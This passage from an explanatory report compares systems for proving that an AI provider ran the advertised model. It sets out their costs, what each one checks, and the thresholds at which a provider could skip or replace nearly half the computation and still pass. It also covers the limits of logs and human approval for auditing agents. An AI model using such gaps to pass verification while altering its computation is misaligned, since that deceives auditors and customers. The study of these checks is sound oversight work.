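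Until recently such proofs were too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that an earlier system would need 18 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens. That estimate is too pessimistic because it multiplies the time for one pass through the model by the number of tokens, when a prover can handle a whole finished reply together. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) does this for 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of 6.4 cents, using a single graphics processor and a model with 32 billion parameters.

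Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented another system, FlashProve, which also hides the model's weights. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve's overhead is 70 to 95 times. The table's details of FlashProve's coverage come from Solberg, who develops a rival system. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) presents the third system, which is a separate project despite its name.

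| | Sable | FlashProve | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on | Models of about 30 billion parameters | A model of 400 billion parameters | Mainly models of up to 4 billion parameters |
| Proving time | 41 to 50 times the normal computation | 70 to 95 times | 450 seconds for one proof with a 0.6-billion-parameter model |
| Size of a proof | 106 to 477 MiB | About 19 MB | 8 MiB |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes | Intended, but part of the security argument is unfinished |
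| What it checks | Every token, the random choices and where the reply stops | One token by default, or every token by a looser test | Random samples of the computation and tokens |

Sable and FlashProve both replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers, so the computation gives exactly the same result every time. This changes the model slightly. The whole-number version of Solberg's main test model gives the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. The proof covers the answers customers receive only if the provider serves the whole-number version.

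Song wants to leave the provider's normal service unchanged. The system records the computation as it happens and afterwards proves that randomly chosen parts fall within rounding error. If half of the parts are bad, the probability that 105 samples all miss them is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of passing the check.

At the default threshold of 50%, a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Song argues that common frauds, such as switching to a cheaper model, would fail because they make nearly all of the computation bad. Lowering the threshold to 10% would catch smaller frauds, but it requires 2,073 samples instead of 315, so each proof takes roughly 6.6 times as much work.

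In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) report a scheme with far less overhead, which adds less than 1% to the provider's time. They measure how well it withstands particular attacks, which is weaker evidence than a proof covering every possible change to the computation.

A provider can also produce a proof long after the event by running the prompt again. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which applies sampled proofs to models of up to 70 billion parameters, states that proving a replay is not evidence that the original run took place. A replay may be enough for a customer who wants to know whether the advertised model would have given this answer, but an investigator who needs to know what an agent received and did on a particular day still needs a record from that day.

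### What stays out of reach

Some policies can't be checked from log entries alone because they require judgement. Zhao's example is a rule that an agent "discloses no identifying information". The records can show which document the agent sent and to whom, but somebody has to read the document and decide whether a stranger could work out who it describes. A verdict on P-7 also doesn't determine who is legally responsible for the email to the press.

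Brundage and colleagues noted that even after someone has shown a developer's claim to be false, the people harmed by AI often lack the power to make the developer correct the violation. They concluded that regulation would have to compel developers to provide evidence on important claims.

Outsiders will have the most trouble establishing what the person who approved an action understood. The EU AI Act requires that those who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Zhao points out that neither a click in a chat window nor a formal grant is evidence of that understanding or awareness. Requiring more clicks could leave approvers understanding less, since people who must approve every email separately may stop reading them. This is partly why Zhao accepts a single grant for a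 batch of documents.

In state B, the records show that Alvarez approved the right attachment for the right recipient, but not whether Alvarez opened it. The firm could log how long the document was on the screen, or occasionally include an email that nobody should approve and see whether Alvarez refuses it. That would measure how carefully Alvarez usually checks, but not what Alvarez understood at 10:02 on 4 March.
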